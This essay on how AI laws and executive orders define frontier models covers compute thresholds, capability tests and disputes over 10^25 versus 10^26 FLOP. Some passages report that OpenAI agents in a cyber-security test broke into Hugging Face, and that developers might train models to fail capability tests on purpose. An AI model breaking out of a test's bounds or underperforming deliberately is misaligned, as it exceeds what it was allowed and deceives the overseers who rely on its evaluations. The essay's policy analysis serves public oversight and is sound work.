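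The paper warns that rules for fast-moving technology tend to become outdated and ineffective if nobody can update them quickly and often. It again cites the American export controls on computers, where even the unit, millions of theoretical operations per second, eventually became obsolete. Frontier-model rules would have the same problem if training compute became a poor indicator of capability, and changing the 10^26 threshold would not fix it.

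Agencies can change rules faster than legislatures can change laws, but the process is still slow. A federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China.

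#### How much an agency may decide

American courts have also become less willing to let agencies define terms. Until 2024, under a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference, they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous federal statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright*.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that it covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. A court today would probably decide for itself which reading was better, unless it found that Congress had given the department the power to define the term.

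"Small" is a gradable adjective like "capable", and a federal law regulating "highly capable" models without further detail would be open to the same lawsuit. Congress can avoid this by explicitly authorising an agency to define the term. These doctrines concern federal agencies, and state courts have their own rules on deference, so the paper's analysis is only a rough guide to what New York's office could do.

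The authorisation is then difficult to word. An agency that may only adjust a compute number can't switch to another measure when compute stops working, but one that may choose any criteria faces the "major questions doctrine", under which courts want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political significance. The paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses compute for ten years, until someone invents a kind of AI that needs very little of it. When the agency adds a capability test to cover the new systems, a court might decide that Congress never clearly approved such a large extension.

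#### Definitions that update themselves

A legislature can avoid some of this by writing a definition that changes without an amendment, as the early draft of SB 1047 tried to do with its performance test. But somebody still has to work out how much compute is enough in a given year, and the paper points out that an agency without explicit power to do so could be challenged in court.

Lawmakers could also define frontier models by how little people know about them. American chemicals law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the United States, and any substance not on it is legally "new" and needs approval. A similar rule for AI would cover unfamiliar models until regulators understood their capabilities and risks. Unlike the summit definition, it would not stop covering a model just because a rival had overtaken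 it. But deciding whether a model is well understood takes far more judgement than checking a chemical against a list.

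## The dispute of 2026 over 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

California, New York and Illinois apply their laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as high and equal to the EU's. The dispute that followed was partly about start-ups and partly about whether training compute still indicates which models are powerful.

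### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic (2026) set out the plan in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would have duties if

C > 10^25 FLOP and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion),

where C is the training compute of its largest model, R is its yearly revenue from AI and S is its yearly spending on AI research and development. It would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months and bring in an independent evaluator.

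The money tests correct two oddities in the state laws, which use only a company's total revenue. Under these tests, a rich start-up without a product would have full duties because of its spending, and a supermarket chain that trained one large model would have none because grocery sales do not count as AI revenue.

Anthropic says the plan covers models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", but neither condition for coverage tests what a model can do. The 10^25 figure is based on the company's current understanding of how much training compute a dangerous model needs. Anthropic accepts that this amount may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make more sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, but the framework does not specify whether the agency could change the number.

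Capability matters only at a later stage, and neither stage has a ceiling. A developer would have to publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities and tests, when it releases a model materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than any it has released before. This threshold moves only with the developer's own releases, so a rival's release could not exempt anyone.

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represents the framework's proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), calls it an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

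Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge. Training compute would therefore help determine who must test and report, but could not by itself stop a release. Baker Botts describes the revenue and spending tests as part of the framework and does not say whether the draft includes them.

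### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the draft bill on X in October. He wrote that its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the post and gives the draft's threshold as 10^25 FLOP. On 30 November Sacks added that this is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He argued that small firms would find the costs harder to absorb, which would favour the large laboratories (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

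The factor of 100 is plausible. Kumar and Manning estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year, and at that rate the largest run grows a hundredfold in about three years. In 2023, three years before the dispute, the most capable model was GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so 10^25 is roughly where the frontier of training compute was that year.

The claim about start-ups is weaker because EconoTimes' account of his argument leaves out the financial thresholds. The table applies California's law and Anthropic's framework to five invented companies.

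| Company | Largest model (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | California | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $150 million | no duties | no duties |
| Rich laboratory, no product yet | 4 × 10^26 | none | $2 billion | lighter duties | full duties |
| Supermarket chain | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | $100 million | full duties | no duties |
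| Large, efficient laboratory | 6 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $2 billion | no duties | full duties |
| Fast-growing software firm | 2 × 10^25 | $600 million | $300 million | no duties | full duties |

Sacks seems to have a small start-up in mind. The framework would not cover such a company, since training a model above 10^25 FLOP isn't enough to bring a developer under it.

His word "eventually" is easier to defend. A software firm with $100 million in AI revenue that triples every year passes $500 million in about 18 months. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation, but at 3 per cent a year that only raises it to about $580 million after five years, and AI companies' revenue has been growing much faster than prices. The firm in the last row may still think of itself as a start-up when its duties begin. "Most of Silicon Valley" still overstates it, since few firms both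 train models of this size and earn that much from AI.

The defence also depends on the final bill keeping the money tests and on nobody lowering them. The same worry came up over the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, its full licensing scheme applies only above very large revenue and spending thresholds. The first critic he came across accepted that the bill would not end the open release of models, but condemned it because a regulator could move the thresholds. Mowshowitz finds this unreasonable because no bill on catastrophic risk could rule out every misuse of its powers. A legislature could narrow the disagreement by requiring its own vote before anyone lowers the money tests.

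With the money tests in place, the compute condition excludes very few large companies. California's vetoed bill implied a rate of $100 million for 10^26 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^25 costs about $10 million, or 1 per cent of the spending test of $1 billion a year on AI research. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore matters most for companies like the efficient laboratory in the fourth row, which are rich but train below the state laws' compute threshold.

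### How much compute Claude models used

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company is partly in that position, since most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, the state laws do not treat those models as frontier models. Anthropic can still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but the duty to publish information about each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones.

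McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts, and nobody outside the company has checked the claim. The counting method could easily determine whether a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, since the state laws don't settle whether to count the compute used to generate training text. Suppose a developer uses 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the initial run and the training steps of reinforcement learning. Generating the model's answers during reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25. Producing artificial training data takes another 1.5 × 10^25, and counting it puts the model over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. It also matters whether several releases share an initial run, and whether the full compute of that run counts toward each of them.

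The statement and Sacks's figure of 10^27 may both be true, though they seem to conflict. "Most Claude models" includes small and cheap ones, and Anthropic's strongest model may have used ten times as much compute as the others. In that case, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the model that matters most. Alternatively, Claude models near the top of the field may have used a tenth or less of the compute that Sacks attributes to leading models, in which case the threshold misses some of the models the laws are meant to cover. His figure is approximate, and EconoTimes gives no breakdown by model. Compute totals for each model, calculated by a published method, would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

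Anthropic has an interest here, since the disclosure supports the threshold it wants Congress to adopt. But the lower threshold would also bring more of its own models under the law.

### California's report and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California law already required developers to report serious incidents, but only those involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations to extend the definition of a serious incident to "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026).

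California's Government Operations Agency answered with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it wrote in consultation with the emergency services office and outside experts. It is dated 16 November and is not binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The governor presented it two days later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

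McCandlish cites this report in the argument over compute. The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* include binding standards, licensed auditors, emergency shutdowns and faster incident reports, but no change to the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Random Lengths News' account of the governor's announcement doesn't mention the number either. The remedy the accounts describe for the Hugging Face attack is a broader definition of an incident. According to Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two.

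The broader definition closes only one of two possible gaps. The reporting duty covers only frontier models, so a developer still would not have to report an attack on another company by a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. Whether this gap mattered for the Hugging Face attack depends on how much compute OpenAI used to train the models involved.

The threshold may also carry over into California's next legislation. Wiblin describes the proposed standards as binding on "every large frontier AI company". If legislators use the existing legal term "large frontier developer", a company whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP will not have to meet the standards, however capable those models are.

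Under the plan, companies would also report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. The cap would limit an activity without changing the definition of a frontier model. Measuring the share raises its own problem because, as Wiblin warns, the law has to define AI research in a way that companies can't evade by relabeling their work.

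In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting too long may leave society exposed. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence about risk. This gives some support to a lower threshold for reporting duties, since the law obtains little evidence about models it doesn't cover. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

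An earlier group of experts had advised California against relying on compute alone. Its June 2025 report proposed thresholds that the state could update and that combined a model's capabilities, number of users and level of risk (Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*). SB 53, which followed three months later, still defined a frontier model by compute.

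### Why compute and capability come apart

Better algorithms are the most familiar reason that the same amount of compute can produce a more capable model over time. At the rates of improvement that Bas cited, a run of 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 could do what took between 7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27 in late 2023. Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 FLOP marks the 2023 frontier in compute, but a model just above it in late 2026 could be well ahead of GPT-4 while using half its compute.

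Developers can also start from a model that is already capable. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from a think tank that wants a different definition, names distillation and three other ways to do this:

- Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and at 4 bits it takes up 35.
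- Pruning deletes the parameters that contribute least.
- Sparse upcycling copies parts of a finished model to build a mixture of experts, which then needs much less training than one built from nothing.

All four can produce a capable model for a fraction of the original cost, but distillation is the main loophole in the state laws because the larger model's training compute probably doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. Anthropic's framework would have developers report outsiders' attempts to distil their models without permission, which helps protect the larger model but doesn't help classify an existing smaller one.

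The other large gap is the computation a model uses while answering. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, and they usually do better on hard problems when they can write more. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time spends

2 × 10^11 × 10^5 = 2 × 10^16 FLOP

on an answer of 100,000 tokens, a hundred times what it spends on one of 1,000 tokens. If its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the training took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. About 600 million long answers use as much again, and none of that counts towards the threshold.

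Users can get a similar effect by trying again. If a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 20 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

This only helps when someone can recognise a success, which is often easy with a software attack because it either works or doesn't. Two models with the same training compute may therefore pose quite different dangers, depending on how much their users can spend on running them. A low training threshold can't correct for this difference, and can only increase the chance that someone has tested the model.

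### Compute as a first filter

Compute still has an advantage over any capability test, because a developer knows it before the model exists and can put security in place before there are any weights to steal. By the time a capability test is possible, the developer may already be using the model internally.

Compute is also harder to fake than benchmark performance. A developer may be able to train a model to do badly on a benchmark, but to hide nine tenths of a large training run, it would have to hide nine tenths of the chips or the time. Developers far below the threshold, such as a university group that has used 10^22 FLOP, also don't need a lawyer or an evaluator to know that they are exempt.

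These are reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine, and they don't show that a model above the line is dangerous. How low the line should be depends on what the law requires of the models above it. Suppose 100 models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and five of them are dangerous. Twenty of the 100 also exceed 10^26, including three of the dangerous ones. If the law requires testing that costs $2 million per model, the lower line costs an extra $160 million and finds two more dangerous models, at $80 million each. That is worth the money if each could do $1 billion in damage. If the law instead requires a licence that costs $50 million per model, the lower line costs an extra $4 billion, or $2 billion for each additional dangerous model, and the higher line looks better.

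The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of dangerous models in either group. But they show why Sacks and Anthropic can disagree about 10^25 without disagreeing about how capable such models are. Anthropic wants testing, outside evaluation and regular reports, which cost more than a single test and probably much less than a licence. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research seems able to afford them.

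The plan would be easier to defend if developers could get harmless models exempted. In the EU, a provider can at least argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Anthropic's criteria don't allow for this, so a developer whose tests repeatedly found nothing dangerous would still have to write risk reports every six months.

### How many models, and an alternative

The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows over time. The first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, counting only notable models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. At that pace the total would nearly double every year. The article concludes that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will eventually cover a couple of hundred.

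Those are counts of models, but the burden falls on companies, and 200 models might come from 20 developers with ten models each. The projections also depend on outside estimates where companies don't publish their figures. If McCandlish is right about the Claude models, some estimates for leading developers may be too high, and the number of models above the threshold may grow more slowly than Epoch expects.

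The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with companies on testing AI, to write a "dynamic definition". The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks that the laws address, and the federal body would consult companies and update it regularly. The proposal is a procedure for writing a definition, so it doesn't yet include a threshold. Companies would also have some influence over where the threshold is set, as they would have under Microsoft's 2023 plan.

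Under the article's proposal, this definition should follow the capabilities that create the risk and also keep the category to a "relatively small number of models". These aims may conflict, because following a dangerous capability calls for a fixed threshold, while keeping the category small calls for a moving one. The article praises the EU for its moving definition, but the article's own proposal reads more like a fixed one. Congress would have to tell the body which aim takes priority when they conflict.

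## The US order of June 2026: a secret test of cyber capability

President Trump told federal agencies to write a definition based on capabilities two months before the Center for Data Innovation asked for a federal one. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models". A model qualifies under a classified test of its "advanced cyber capabilities", presumably skills such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Training compute is not a criterion, although it was in the federal order of 2023.

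### What the order provides

The official text of the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Instead, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is a military intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" and determine the threshold at which a model should count. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian body that usually works on such tests, was only one of those they had to consult.

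The director of the NSA makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The order is slightly unclear about what the director decides. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to the threshold. The order doesn't name the official who compares a particular model with it, and provides only that developers can "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the director to determine the threshold and compare models with it.

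The order provides no procedure for appealing a designation, and section 5 states that the order creates no right enforceable in court. This matters less than it would in the EU, because designation brings no duties. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, or may decline. This period comes before release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences, though news reports tend to describe it as the 30 days before public release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

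Section 3 also states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against two Anthropic models ten days later.

### A framework that few people have seen

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but would not say what it contained (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Those present could not scan or photograph the document, so the industry has been working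 largely from memory.

Outsiders know the definition only through people briefed on those meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, they describe a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

If this account is right, the framework has changed the category. A score on a cyber test can be a fixed threshold, but "state-of-the-art" suggests a moving one, so a model might leave the category when rivals overtake it, as under the summit definition. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which a cyber test would not detect. The exclusion of open models is unrelated to capability, so two equally capable models would be treated differently if only one company planned to publish its model's weights.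 Yet early review is arguably most useful for the open model, because the company cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

How this wording relates to the NSA's benchmark is unknown. The benchmark may decide whether a state-of-the-art model poses a risk, or officials may use the two separately. Companies did not know either. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, one source summarised the government's definition by saying that developers will know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean".

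The process has nonetheless begun. Sam Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish results or even confirm that a review took place. Outsiders don't know whether the NSA designated Astra, so they can't use it to work out where the threshold lies.

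The administration has since put more public effort into a separate agreement. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the model scrutiny ordered in June. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so it needs no threshold for coverage.

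A second order of 29 September made the government's switch to the term "super intelligence" official, but the switch does not raise the threshold for a covered frontier model. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), agencies need not alter earlier presidential actions, and the new term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" for now.

### What a cyber test catches

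A capability test can find models that a compute threshold misses. Suppose a company distils a small model from a larger one, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the small model is excellent at breaking into computer networks. It is too small for the state laws and Anthropic's proposed federal threshold, but would qualify under the order if it scored high enough. A huge model that is poor at hacking would not qualify, and its developer would not need to prove anything about its other abilities.

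Officials can also revise the test when new kinds of attack appear, without waiting for a legislature. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that classification gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews "without public notice or consultation". The NSA's director could double the number of covered models without anyone outside the process necessarily hearing of it, whereas California's legislators would have to vote in public to change the state's 10^26 threshold.

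The NSA can test a model before release only if the company submits it. The company with the efficient small model can decline to take part, and it may not suspect that it has anything to submit. The NSA could presumably still test the model once it was on sale. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal to take part among the possible gaps in coverage, along with criteria that are too narrow and a review too short to find the risks.

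Cyber skill is also a poor guide to other dangers. A model could be mediocre at hacking and still give expert help with growing a virus. Unlike the federal order of 2023, the benchmark covers only cyberattacks. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in September that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. The broader phrase in the unpublished framework may cover these other dangers, but only if officials have a test to go with it.

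Any test result is an estimate too. Imagine that the benchmark has 100 independent tasks and that a model must solve at least 50 of them. A model that solves each task with a probability of 45 per cent belongs below the line, but its score has a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 5 tasks,

so it reaches 50 about 18 per cent of the time. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 200, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. A developer placed wrongly by a short test would want to know how long the test was and ask for another attempt. The order guarantees neither.

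### How much has to be secret

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. Publishing tasks that measure real hacking skill may reveal unpatched vulnerabilities or the NSA's own methods. Published tasks also end up in training data, and a model may then score well only because it has seen the answers.

These reasons apply more to the tasks than to the threshold. Examination boards keep their questions secret but publish the pass mark. An agency could similarly describe the threshold in words, for example by saying that a model counts if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Legislators could then debate whether the threshold was too high or too low without seeing the tasks.

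Developers may aim just below a published level, but this is much less of a problem with a sound capability test than with a compute threshold, because a model that can't do what the threshold describes is less dangerous in that respect. A developer could still train a model to do badly on purpose, as Bas feared. Secret tasks make this harder, since the model may not recognise the test. A secret pass mark adds little, because a developer determined to cheat can have the model fail nearly every task.

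A large developer could use the government's answers to estimate the secret threshold. Suppose it has its own cyber test that closely tracks the NSA's, and knows that the threshold lies within a range of 32 points on that test. Each time it submits a model that scores in the middle of the remaining range, the answer "covered" or "not covered" halves that range, so four answers narrow it to 2 points. The order invites questions about models still under development, which would make this easier. A newcomer with its first model would have no such information. Nolan (2026) reports a similar complaint from critics, who warn that Washington may be deciding who gets a head start as long as the rules stay hidden.

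The public now has less evidence from other sources, too. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the federal testing centre in the Commerce Department has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. If the centre still published leading models' results on cyber tasks, outsiders could at least form an opinion about which models ought to qualify.

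### Defenders and critics

The White House defends the order partly by saying, in a statement quoted by PBS, that it is not overseeing all new models, and that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Reviewing only models with strong cyber skills keeps most developers out of the process, and the review gives the government and operators of critical infrastructure time to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. The Congressional Research Service also sees a chance of earlier detection, but warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

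IAPS, an AI policy think tank, concedes that the order concentrates on cyber security but argues that it begins to build institutions the country will need as other capabilities advance. This is a reasonable defence of starting with one danger, because cyber skill is comparatively easy to test, while nobody can safely run a full test of a biological weapon. The defence would be stronger if the agencies had said which danger they will address next. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a broader shift from public discussion of AI safety towards assessment by national security agencies.

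Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the voluntary approach and calls the order a step in the right direction, but he objects that the NSA's criteria are vague. He also worries about the government's role in choosing trusted partners, which he told The Register could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware reports that the Defense Department had by then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic was fighting in court.

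The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the benchmark will remain classified, but objects to the NSA both writing the standard and applying it, which leaves nobody to catch the agency's mistakes. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, and that the standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation favours these centres because they don't depend on money from AI developers, but they do work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could spot a badly designed task or a scoring error, but it is less certain that they would tell their sponsor its threshold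 was in the wrong place.

### Two models restricted by letter

The government restricted two models without any published threshold ten days after the order took effect and before the benchmark was due. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

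The legal basis was export control, not Executive Order 14409. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item without first publishing a rule. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, written after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, identifies the directive as one of these "is informed" letters. The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies and a section of the regulations on military intelligence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. US rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so an export control could apply inside Anthropic's offices.

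*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the stated worry was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details. It understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, which the company considered a narrow problem. Both accounts can be true, since the government could have named a general danger without describing the finding that prompted the letter. If Anthropic's understanding was correct, the government acted because of a belief about the safeguards, and no threshold based on the models' underlying abilities would have predicted the timing.

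The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for the directive. But the firm calls it "without precedent" to require licences worldwide on these grounds, for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The Harvard essay raises the more basic question of whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply.

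The restriction lasted 18 days. In a letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The secret benchmark involves more procedure, because the NSA's director must consult other officials.

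Naming two models made clear which ones the restriction covered. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, stayed available. But Anthropic could not have known before 5:21 p.m. that its models exceeded any threshold, and a rival with an equally capable model could not tell whether that model would be restricted next. The episode may also affect how voluntary the June order is in practice. A developer might submit its next model early to try to avoid a sudden letter, or keep quiet about the model's cyber capabilities for fear of prompting one.

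## Developers' named capability levels and the tests behind them

The NSA keeps its threshold secret, but several AI companies publish theirs. They describe something a model might be able to do, name that level of capability "High" or "Critical", for example, and promise certain precautions for models that reach it. Anyone can read and debate these capability thresholds, but it is harder to find out whether a particular model has reached one, because that depends on the tests.

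### Levels written as abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases a danger that already exists, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework covers only severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

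In cyber security, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well protected) targets or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal.

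These definitions are much more specific than "highly capable", but "many" and "reasonably hardened" are still matters of degree. OpenAI's descriptions also vary. In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI describes High as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, and such models need not automate anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already raised the concern that a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. It also said the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". OpenAI announced the first model to reach that threshold less than 17 months after publishing the framework.

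The companies' levels for biological and chemical weapons differ mainly in whom a model helps and what it helps them do. The Google DeepMind entry comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Level | Whom the model helps | With what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | people with a basic technical background | known biological or chemical threats |
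| OpenAI Critical | experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work through connected equipment | a highly dangerous new threat, or any regulated or new biological threat if the model does all the work |
| Anthropic CB-1 | people with basic technical training | known weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic CB-2 | stronger groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources | new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
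| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | people or groups with low to medium resources | weapons of this class, if the help adds expected harm on a severe scale |

Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds of this kind "critical capability levels", whereas OpenAI uses "Critical" only for the top of its scale. The Google DeepMind level in the table is closer to OpenAI's High. If both companies report a "critical" biological capability, they may be describing quite different models.

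OpenAI and Anthropic also each leave a gap between their lower and higher levels. A model might greatly help a skilled team with a known weapon but help a beginner very little. On the wording alone, it would reach neither the lower level, which concerns beginners, nor the higher one, which mostly concerns new weapons.

OpenAI measures a model's help to beginners against the tools that were available in 2021. Help therefore counts even if a rival's free chatbot already provides it, and the threshold can't rise just because other companies release stronger models. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the threshold stays the same, but OpenAI may relax its own safeguards under certain conditions, one of which is that it says so publicly.

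### Compute, capability and risk

Harm depends on people as well as on the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute and capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

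Koessler and her co-authors argue that training compute should only be used to pick out models for closer examination, because it is available early but is a very imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safety measures. They consider risk thresholds the ideal trigger, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable, so for now risk thresholds should mostly help companies decide where to set the capability thresholds.

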